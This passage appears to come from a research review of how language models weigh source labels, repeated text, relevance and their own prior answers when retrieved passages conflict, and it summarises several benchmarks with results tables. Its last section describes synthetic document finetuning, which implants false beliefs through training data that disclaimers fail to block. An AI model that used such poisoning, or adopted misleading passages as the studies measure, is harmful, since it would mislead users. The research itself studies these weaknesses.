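All three models did worse on real news, which suggests that style had helped them with the synthetic documents. Style may not explain the whole difference, though, because an unreliable news site is also a better source on a politician's clothes than fan fiction is on a budget. Most of Gemini's errors were abstentions. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases and gave the unreliable article's answer in only about 2%. When the researchers asked it to explain its abstentions, it typically said that the documents conflicted and that the one from Reuters was more trustworthy. It had ranked the sources correctly but didn't act on the ranking, which in this case made it too cautious rather than making it repeat a bad source.

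The newest models in these experiments, o3 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the others on the single-source task, so their near-total failure wasn't inevitable even then. The error rates therefore aren't reliable estimates for current models.

### 132 news outlets

Isolating the effect of a source's name requires presenting the same claim under different names with nothing else changed. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this in Learn2Discern, the benchmark behind their definition of source discernment. They used 4,248 questions with numerical answers, including trivia, real search queries, and obscure statistics such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They multiplied the true value by one third, one half, one, two or three and attributed the result to a news outlet.

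The researchers picked the 132 outlets by taking 22 for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity, so that a model that favored popular outlets would not appear to favor reliable ones. They measured reliability with a composite of several existing ratings of news sites, and popularity with a measure based on links between websites.

Let $P_1$ be the model's first estimate, $P_2$ its second, $C$ the outlet's claim, $T$ the truth and $S$ the outlet's reliability. The size of the update is $\Delta=|P_1-P_2|$. Source discernment is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho(\Delta,S)$, which is 1 if the updates rise perfectly in line with reliability and 0 if the two are unrelated. For truth discernment, the researchers first calculate how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first estimate,

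$$I=|P_1-T|-|C-T|,$$

and then take the correlation $\rho(\Delta,I)$. If the true value is 40 and the model's estimate is 50, a claim of 40 gives $I=10$, and a claim of 20 gives $I=-10$. A model with good truth discernment would move further in the first case.

Across almost 670,000 trials, none of the 13 models had a source discernment above 0.06. These scores combine trials using a plain question with trials using one of four longer prompts, such as one asking the model to consider the outlet's reliability. The table shows results for seven of the models. The second column covers pairs of outlets making the same claim about the same question. It gives the share of pairs in which the model moved further for the more reliable outlet, where 0.50 is chance.

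| Model | Source discernment | Moved further for better outlet | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 78% |
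| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 56% |

The update is measured in the units of the question, so a small revision to a country's population counts as far larger than a big revision to a percentage. This variation is unrelated to the source and pushes the correlation towards zero. Comparing matched pairs avoids the problem because both updates concern the same question and claim, but the result is still close to chance.

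Matched pairs have their own weakness. The researchers count ties as half, so a model that keeps its estimate under both outlets, or adopts the claim under both, scores 0.50 however well it might distinguish the outlets on harder questions. But ties alone wouldn't explain a score of 0.52. Even if four fifths of the pairs were ties, the more reliable outlet would have had the larger effect in only 60% of the rest.

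Ignorance of the outlets explains part of the failure. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite. A model that followed its own ratings faithfully would still have fallen well short of perfect source discernment, but its score should have been much closer to 0.41 than to 0.03. Asking for a rating before the answer also changed how the models updated, which matters for testing possible fixes.

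Another possible explanation is that models treat "this outlet said the answer is 20" as hearsay. The outlet's reputation would matter less if it may not have made the claim. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified the claim's source, or presented the claim as a search result. With 2,000 trials for each model and wording, source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, and no result differed significantly from that for the plain question. Each figure had an uncertainty of about ±0.04, so the test could have missed a slight improvement but not a large one.

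An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence on the models' responses as its reliability did, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. But both correlations are very small, and the models mostly responded to a claim the same way whoever made it, so it would be misleading to say that they trusted popular outlets.

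Newer and larger models usually had better truth discernment. It rose from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5, and from −0.07 to 0.09 between two generations of Gemini Flash, although it was lower in Qwen2.5 14B than in Qwen2.5 7B. Source discernment did not follow this trend. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher than their smaller versions, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini and worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, so some of its low score may be justified by near-certainty, but not on questions where its first estimate was wrong.

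Better truth discernment also can't replace source discernment where retrieval is most useful. To reject a false number because it looks wrong, a model needs some idea of the right one. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made a higher proportion of helpful updates on question sets they already answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set). When a model knows almost nothing about a question, the source's name may be its only evidence about whether to believe the claim.

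### Experts and their titles

Learn2Discern's results seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that a professor's suggestion influenced small models much more than a dog's. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested such differences in authority in more detail. It gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a certain person thought the answer was a particular option. In medicine, that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year medical student, a chief medical resident or a board-certified physician. The other subjects had similar ranges of expertise, such as high school student to professor.

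Suggestions from people with more medical training generally had more effect, whether they were right or wrong. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 54% of one set of medical exam questions correctly without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points if it came from a first-year student, 3 from a third-year student, 9 from a resident and 36 from a physician. A correct suggestion from the physician raised its accuracy by 38 points.

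A physician's opinion on a medical question should count for more than a student's, so this is the right pattern by the standard of source discernment, though Mammen and colleagues call it an authority bias. With the physician's suggestion, the model answered about 92% of questions correctly when the physician was right and 19% when the physician was wrong. Deferring to physicians would improve its accuracy if they got more than about 48% of the questions right. The experiment didn't measure how accurate physicians are on these questions, so it can't show whether the model deferred too much.

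The results are weaker in mathematics. The researchers took answers directly from the models' scores for the option letters, without having them write out any reasoning, and most models did little better than random guessing on five-option algebra problems. Wrong suggestions even raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on these problems. Because the models wrote out no reasoning, the finding that "reasoning models" were just as susceptible doesn't show that reasoning fails to help.

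In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with a wrong answer. They tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, the same exam questions that Guo and colleagues used. The user said they believed a wrong option was correct, either without further detail or after claiming to be a beginning, intermediate or advanced student of the subject, or a professor. When the user gave only the opinion, the models agreed 64% of the time on average. Claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

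Wang and colleagues gave the expertise to the user, whereas Mammen and colleagues gave it to someone else. A model may agree with a user for reasons unrelated to whether the user is likely to be right, which could hide any effect of a title. Consistent with this, "I believe the answer is B" produced more agreement than "They believe the answer is B". The titles may also have been poor evidence. The example of an advanced user is a professor of computer science, a title that has little bearing on most of MMLU's 57 subjects unless the wording changed to match the question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates related from unrelated expertise for this kind of comparison. The seven models also included OPT and Pythia, older models that were not trained to follow instructions, so some of them may have made little use of anything in the prompt beyond the suggested letter.

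A more credible source can also raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with a passage that contained the correct answer. The passage came from either a reputable authority or a less credible source (an anonymous post or a private individual). Both models stated higher numerical confidence with the more credible source, but they answered slightly more questions correctly with the less credible one.

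Besides stated confidence, Kim and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer. In GPT-4o, this probability didn't rise with the credibility of the source. A model can therefore report more confidence because of a good source while the probabilities that determine its answer stay about the same or fall. The passages for the two kinds of source were worded differently, though, so the name of the source may not have caused all of the difference.

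Across the experiments, generic descriptions of a third party, such as "professor" or "physician", had the largest effects, and the names of news outlets had the smallest. One possible reason is that the word "physician" implies medical knowledge, while a model has to recall an outlet's record before it can use the name. The models rated outlets with moderate accuracy, which fits this explanation, but they didn't act even on those ratings, so the explanation is incomplete. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the unnamed "subject expert" also led GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give up some of their correct answers, so the effect of titles isn't limited to small or old models.

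## What moves the answer instead of the label

The names of news outlets hardly affected the answers in Learn2Discern, so something else must determine whether a model adopts a claim. An obvious candidate is the passage's own text, which can be relevant, repetitive, detailed or well written. *Content salience* is the influence of these features on the answer, apart from any label.

Experiments can test whether labels have little effect because the passage text crowds them out. If so, editing only a passage's text should change the answer much more than editing only its label. Labels should also have more effect when there is less text, or when the competing passages are equally relevant and well written.

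### Contested questions and real web pages

The claim goes back to *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024). The researchers asked five models yes-or-no questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions. The researchers then searched Google for pages supporting each answer and kept the most relevant passage from each page. The set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

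In each trial, the model received one passage supporting yes, one supporting no, and an instruction to use only the information in the text. The passage that agreed with the model's answer won the trial. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its trials that it won, counting both orders of the passages.

Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary were unrelated to the win rate, and positive tone had at most a small effect. A search model's score for the similarity between the passage and the question strongly predicted the win rate in every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 analysis used only 38 passages, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

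To test whether relevance was the cause, Wan and colleagues edited the passages that argued for yes and compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding marks of credibility, such as scientific references, an author's contact details, or a more objective, technical or confident style, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that increased relevance raised it, including one that only added an opening line stating which question the text was about.

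Being swayed by that added line is the clearest mistake, because the line contains no information about aspartame. Some of the other results are easier to defend. Another model wrote the scientific references on request, and a reader who can't look them up has little reason to find them persuasive. One of the relevance edits added a sentence that stated the passage's answer outright, which made the passage clearer as well as more relevant.

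Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. But they left web addresses, publication dates and page headings out of the prompts, so they tested signs of credibility within the text rather than provenance labels. Their results support the prediction about editing the text, but they did not test the one about editing the label.

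### Distracting passages

A passage can look relevant without containing the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much such passages mislead a model. They gave it a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that it replies with anything else:

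$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p).$$

Irrelevant passages that a search system ranked higher were more distracting on average. Adding a second ranking step, which normally improves search results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Whatever makes a search system rank a passage highly also seems to affect the model that reads it. The seven models tested were distracted by largely the same passages, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.76.

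Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of irrelevant passages. Passages on a related topic that offered no wrong answer were the least distracting. Passages that included a wrong answer but described it as uncertain or false were more distracting. This wording is a confidence label within the text, and a model that used it properly would not be misled.

In one example, a passage described the belief that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as "not actually correct". Falcon 3 3B, a small open model, still answered with that film, although the prompt also contained a passage linking the song to the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 1.0 on Falcon 3 3B but only 0.04 on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

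The distracting effect counts any reply, including a correct one from memory, so it doesn't directly measure how often a model adopts a passage's answer. Accuracy is better evidence of harm. The seven models answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only a correct passage. Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered their accuracy by 5.9 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 11.5 percentage points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

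### Fictional facts in identical tables

Neither of these experiments varied the source, but later work did and found that it can matter. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites two examples. Dai and colleagues (2025) found that political bias strongly influenced which news sources models chose to cite, and Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models systematically preferred some sources of news, academic research and online shopping over others. The experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* held the text constant more strictly than these studies did.

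The researchers started with 373 fictional people, organizations, buildings and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to another plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The models couldn't have learned the right answer in training, because the entities don't exist. Each pair appeared as two tables with the same layout, so neither description was better written or more relevant.

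The sources were also fictional and included newspapers with typical American names, government agencies such as a town's civil registry, private individuals with common names, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues asked the model for the disputed detail and offered the two values as options A and B. They read the probabilities of the two letters without having the model write anything, and repeated each question with the tables in the opposite order.

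Let $C$ be the prompt without sources, and $C'$ the same prompt with table A attributed to source $x$ and table B to source $y$. The *source preference* is

$$SP=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C).$$

If a model picks A with 50% probability when no sources are named, and with 65% probability when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its source preference is 15 percentage points in favor of the newspaper. Subtracting the probability without named sources removes any preference the model has for the value itself or for the letter.

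All 13 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". They also ranked source types in a consistent order, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Within a type, every model favored newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had weak effects.

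This order is sensible, but some of the effects are small. In Gemma 3 4B, attributing one table to a government agency and marking the other as having no source shifted the answer by 29.6 points. With a government agency on one side and a social media user on the other, the shift was only 3.4 points. For comparison, suppose that the agency is right 90% of the time and the user 60%. If the two values start out equally likely, the odds in favor of the agency's value should be

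$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.6/0.4}=6,$$

which would take it from 50% to 86%, a shift of 36 points. Gemma 3 4B responded much more to whether a table had a source than to what the source was. It is one of the smallest of the 13 models, so larger ones may do better.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. They compared these stated preferences with the preferences shown in the models' answers, across 195 combinations of model and pair of source types. In 139 combinations, the stated preference was in the same direction but significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction. The models' judgments of sources again poorly predicted how they used them.

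Forced choices could exaggerate a preference, because a model has to pick one of the tables even without a good reason. Schuster and colleagues therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered". When neither table had a source, nothing in the prompt favored either value, so a model should nearly always have chosen this option. Of the 13 models, Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest average probability, 59%, and eight gave it less than 10%.

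Adding sources made little difference to abstention in most models. The larger changes went in both directions, with the average probability of abstaining falling from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5 32B and rising from 46% to 56% in Qwen2.5 14B. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### A second copy against a second source

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repeating a claim from a weak source could make models prefer it. They paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media and presented that claim in three ways. In the table below, the change is the average shift in source preference from its level with a single social media table.

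| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change (points) | Side the models preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |

Comparing the rows suggests that a second copy of the table added about 28 to 30 points, while a second user who agreed with the first added about 4 to 6. That is almost the reverse of what should have happened. A second user is new evidence if the two are independent, whether their claim appears in one table or two, but a second copy from the same user adds no evidence and should have changed nothing.

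Most models preferred two unattributed copies of one table to a single copy of another table with a source. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so attribution does weaken the effect somewhat. Schuster and colleagues later reduced the effect of repetition by fine-tuning one of the models.

These results partly support the salience explanation. When the texts were equally relevant and in the same format, labels affected the answers in a consistent and reasonable order, so models don't simply ignore the labels. But an uninformative change to the text overturned that order in every model. The models had to choose a letter immediately, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed the duplicate if they had reasoned first.

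Repetition doesn't always work, either. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis gave models arithmetic problems with a suggested answer, and found that an identical second message had much less effect than a distinct one. Both groups used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. Kawada and Kellis repeated a short report of a number, with no rival report in the prompt, on problems where the models already favored some answers. Schuster and colleagues repeated a whole table that conflicted with another table, on a subject the models knew nothing about.

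### The passage against the prior answer

Fictional facts also remove the influence of the model's prior answer. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested whether models use a passage or their prior answer on almost 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They recorded each model's answer without a passage, then gave the model either the original passage or a version with a different value. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth to ten times the original, and years moved by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

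| Model | Adopted a wrong passage when its prior answer was right | Adopted a right passage when its prior answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. Every model adopted correct passages much more often than wrong ones. The researchers did not vary the source's reliability, so the models must have relied on what they already knew.

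Prior knowledge made models less likely to adopt a passage's answer when they had given their own prior answer a high probability, and also when the passage's answer was far from the truth. For the three models whose token probabilities were available, each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the prior answer reduced adoption by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, adoption would fall by only 45 points as that probability rose from almost zero to near certainty.

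Raw token probabilities can be badly calibrated, which may explain some of this weak response, but they still contained information that the models failed to use. Wu and colleagues compared how high the probability of each answer ranked, with and without the passage, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%. The rate of wrong answers when the model's prior answer was correct fell from 30% to 11%, but the rate of missed corrections from good passages rose from 2% to 9%.

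A wrong passage can also make a model confident in the wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a GPT-4.1 model add plausible errors to the passages supporting a set of questions. They then sampled 15 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With the misleading passages, the share of correct answers per question clustered near zero, so the models were often consistently wrong.

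Zhou and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it saw the misleading passage. The model now answered them wrongly, but an uncertainty score based on its raw token scores stayed low. They calculated this score from the tokens the model was most sure of, so it may miss doubt elsewhere in a reply. The result still suggests that a model's confidence after reading a passage is a poor check on the passage, because the passage has already influenced that confidence.

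### How firmly a model holds its prior answer

Even when a model is confident before reading a passage, the passage can change its answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their leading example, the misleading context was a group of other AI agents that agreed on a wrong answer. A group's unanimous agreement can be a good reason to change an answer, so some of the fall may be justified.

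Repeated sampling measures what a model currently predicts but not its evidence weight, the amount of new evidence needed to change that prediction. Xu and colleagues looked for a better indicator of evidence weight in the model's answers about related facts. If a model can name who held an office in 2012 and can also give many correct details about that person's career, the name is less likely to be an isolated association.

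For a target question $q^*$ with $m$ neighboring questions, their score is

$$S=\hat p(q^*)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(q_i)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The product is a geometric mean, so complete ignorance of even one neighboring fact reduces the score to zero.

Xu and colleagues then compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, all of which the model had answered correctly every time. The table shows how much accuracy fell for each group when another agent in the prompt supplied misleading content.

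| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts (points) | Fall for low-scoring facts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

This pattern is reasonable because a fact that fits with many others should be harder to overturn with a single contrary claim. But the score explains only part of the variation, and even well-connected facts were fairly easy to overturn.

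Kawada and Kellis measured the influence of the prior answer more directly. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before it sees a suggestion and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. For a suggested answer $v$ and the correct answer $y$, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=w\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the push from the suggestion and $w$ is the weight on the prior answer. Bayes' rule requires $w=1$, because the prior odds should count in full. In nine open models solving arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model initially considers the correct answer 100 times as likely as the suggestion, a weight of 0.4 reduces this lead to about 6 to 1 before the suggestion has added anything.

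This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that the average shift hardly depended on the prior probability, which corresponds to a weight close to one. The experiments differed in ways that could matter. Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities directly at the answer position, without the written reasoning that Guo and colleagues allowed, and many of their suggestions had prior probabilities far below 10%, where Guo and colleagues' trend began.

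When the suggestion was presented as a tool's output instead of the user's own statement, the weight on the prior fell in all nine models, by 0.11 to 0.60. In Gemma 4 E4B it fell from 0.60 to zero. Models also adopted wrong numbers more often when the user introduced them with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". Which tool the prompt named made little difference.

In six of the eight models for which Kawada and Kellis could measure it, attributing an answer to a tool instead of a user increased adoption less when the model already considered the answer fairly likely. Labels may therefore have the most influence when the model has no prior view, as with Schuster and colleagues' fictional facts. But part of this pattern could arise because models already adopt likely answers so often that a better source can't raise the rate much. Learn2Discern is also a counterexample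 to the idea that labels matter most when the model has no prior view, because its questions included obscure statistics.

Models were most easily persuaded of their own typical mistakes. For each problem, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that a model gave most often without help, and compared it with similar wrong numbers. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other numbers 6% of the time. Accepting a claim more readily when it matches one's prior answer is partly rational. But it also makes a model that tends to make a common error especially likely to accept a retrieved passage containing that error, whatever the passage's label.

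A model can adopt a claim that it rejects when asked only to check it. In another of Kawada and Kellis's tests, twelve models received a list of logical conditions and a proposed solution that broke at least one of them. When asked only to check the proposal, and allowed to show their work, eleven of the models rejected 90% to 100% of these solutions. When the same solutions appeared as suggestions in a request to solve the problem, all twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3 32B adopted all of them, although it had rejected every one when checking.

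Solving these problems is much harder than checking them. The smallest model solved only 2.6% of them without help, so it usually had no better answer of its own. The models may also have skipped checking the suggestion when the prompt asked for a solution. In similar tests on physics and molecular biology problems, ten of the twelve wrote almost no working before they answered. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer briefly, 45% when it did a little work and 21% when it did the most.

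### Description and explanation

Content salience describes well which changes to a prompt move the answer. Adding a second copy of a table moves it, and so does adding a line that repeats the question. The researchers measured or set these features independently of the answer, by counting copies or recording a passage's search rank. This avoids the circularity of calling a passage salient only because a model adopted it.

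Competition from other text explains the weak effect of labels less well. If other text were crowding labels out, they should have close to their full effect when there is hardly any other text. But the suggestions in Guo and colleagues' accuracy test and the claims in Learn2Discern were only about a sentence long, and the labels still had far too little effect. Competition can explain why a repeated table outweighs a government label, but not why a model responds so little to the difference between 5% and 95% when nothing else in the prompt changes.

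The model's prior answer doesn't explain this gap. Giving that answer too little weight would make the model too easily persuaded by every source, but it wouldn't make the model treat good and bad sources alike. The Bayesian benchmark already accounts for the prior, so a strong prior answer can't explain a log-odds shift that is too small.

Salience also doesn't explain why these features affect the answer so strongly. A model trained to predict text might favor a repeated value because repeated words tend to appear again. A model trained on people's ratings might favor a passage that matches the question because raters liked answers that used the supplied text. Either kind of training could produce the results Wan and colleagues found, so tests of finished models can't easily distinguish between them.

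## What training on raw text teaches about labels

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and later tune it on instructions, human ratings or rewards. Pretraining may give the model plenty of practice at judging a passage by its wording but very little at adjusting to a label, which would explain why content salience influences it strongly and stated percentages influence it weakly.

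For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, pretraining adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose that a document $D$ comes after a label $L$. On average, the most a model can gain by using the label is

$$I(L;D)=H(D)-H(D\mid L),$$

where $H(D)$ is the uncertainty about the document's text without the label and $H(D\mid L)$ is the uncertainty with it. A label is therefore worth using to the extent that it helps predict the words that follow, whether or not those words are true.

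An address like en.wikipedia.org would help a model a lot in predicting a page's text, because it makes an encyclopedic tone and certain headings more likely. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out that these addresses are available, since most pretraining collections come from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. But standard training leaves them out, so to predict the rest of a satirical article, the model has to work out from the article itself that it is satire.

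A model also has difficulty learning what "right 95% of the time" implies about a claim, because it needs text that gives the figure, then the claim, then the truth. Suppose some documents do this for questions with four equally likely answers, and that half of them give the source's accuracy as 95% and half as 55%. A model that ignores the figure can do no better than treat every source as 75% reliable. Using the figure would reduce its average uncertainty about the correct answer by 0.17 bits. If only one document in a thousand reveals the answer, the average gain is 0.00017 bits per document. A web address that made each of 500 tokens 0.01 bits easier to predict would reduce uncertainty by 5 bits, about 30,000 times as much.

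A model that never learned to use the figure could still learn how often claims in text are right. It would then shift its estimate by the same amount for every source, which in this example is 2.20 log-odds. Gemma 4 E2B behaved much like this in Guo and colleagues' accuracy test, shifting by about 1.7 at almost every stated accuracy.

A model can still learn something from labels when the average gain is small, because pretraining covers so much text that models pick up many rare patterns. Weather reports and probability textbooks, for example, do sometimes connect stated chances with outcomes. If this argument is right, models should use percentages weakly, and familiar cues that often come before correct answers, such as "a physician said", should affect them more than a reliability figure invented for an experiment. Earlier results fit this, since an unnamed subject expert changed more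 answers than a source described as 90% accurate in all four of the larger models tested with both.

### Fifty ways to introduce an answer

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, an early test of such cues, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 markers of certainty or source to trivia questions and had the model complete the sentence, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". The markers included hedges ("maybe it's"), boosters ("I'm certain it's"), verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows ("we realize it's"), and evidential markers, which indicate where the information came from ("Wikipedia says it's"). The prompt contained no passage or suggested answer, so the marker applied to whatever the model wrote next.

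The choice of marker changed GPT-3's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on questions about capital cities. It was right only 14% of the time with "We realize it's", but every time with many other markers. On TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, its accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% with expressions of uncertainty and 40% with expressions of certainty.

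Evidential markers as a group, including vague ones such as "they said", improved accuracy on three of the four datasets, although the model hadn't consulted any source. Mentioning a particular source did not consistently improve accuracy across the four. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 66% with "Online says it's" and 63% with the question alone. Next-token training should produce such gains if people tend to write correct information after these phrases.

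Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. Its Stack Exchange section contains users' questions and answers. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who know the answer often soften it to be polite. A model that learned this pattern would be more likely to predict an answer after a hedge.

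Hedging also varies with the type of document. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 markers such as "may" and "suggest" per 100 words in their sample of radiology sentences and 1.54 in their sample of scientific findings. A hedge can therefore help a model recognize a radiology report without making the claim seem less likely.

The percentage stated in a prompt had little to do with GPT-3's accuracy. With "I'm 90% sure it's" in the prompt, the model answered 57% of a sample of TriviaQA questions correctly. Raising the figure to 100% lowered the probability of the correct answer in 21 of 28 comparisons. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%" in the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. GPT-3 seems to have responded more to how people use such percentages than to what they mean.

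The corpus counts show only a correlation, and they come from one website and cover a handful of phrases. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on text with the pattern reversed, which would have tested the explanation directly. Some of the swings may also be unrelated to confidence. After "we realize it's", a writer is more likely to continue with "difficult" than with the name of a city, so the model may have failed to give an answer.

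Later models in the same study showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

| Model | Boosters | Hedges | Verbs presupposing truth | Other verbs | Evidential markers | Non-evidential markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 39% | 47% | 35% | 47% | 45% | 43% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59% | 64% | 56% | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 77% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The second model is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. The advantage of hedges over boosters fell from almost 8 points in GPT-3 to 3 in GPT-4, the newest model tested, so it is unclear whether current models still answer better after a hedge. Modern chat models usually write a new reply instead of completing the user's sentence, which probably weakens the effect further.

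### Training on documents marked false

Pretraining also teaches a model facts, so a label could affect which claims it learns. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with explicit warnings. It used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which one model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that assume a false claim is true. Another model trains on them with the ordinary next-token objective. In one case, the documents treated 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the standard temperature for baking a cake.

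The usual training set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. After training, the researchers asked it questions without the documents in the prompt. They judged how much the model believed the claim by whether its answers and reasoning were consistent with the claim, including when it was challenged.

In the warning experiments, every synthetic document began with a disclaimer. The shortest version described the document as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and identified its untrue parts. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

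The disclaimers reduced belief only in the most implausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, including invented news events and technical falsehoods. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models could easily recognize them as false. They either didn't use this ability during training, or used it and learned the claims anyway.

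The next-token argument predicts this result. Learning "450°F" from one document about cakes helps the model predict it in the next, whether or not both begin with a warning. Treating the claim as false doesn't help the model predict anything later in the documents.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and found no strong effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on a few tests, but the cause is unclear because this edit changed more of the text and often made it more generic. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so training on 40,000 could have implanted a claim whatever its apparent source, hiding an effect that might have been visible with less training.

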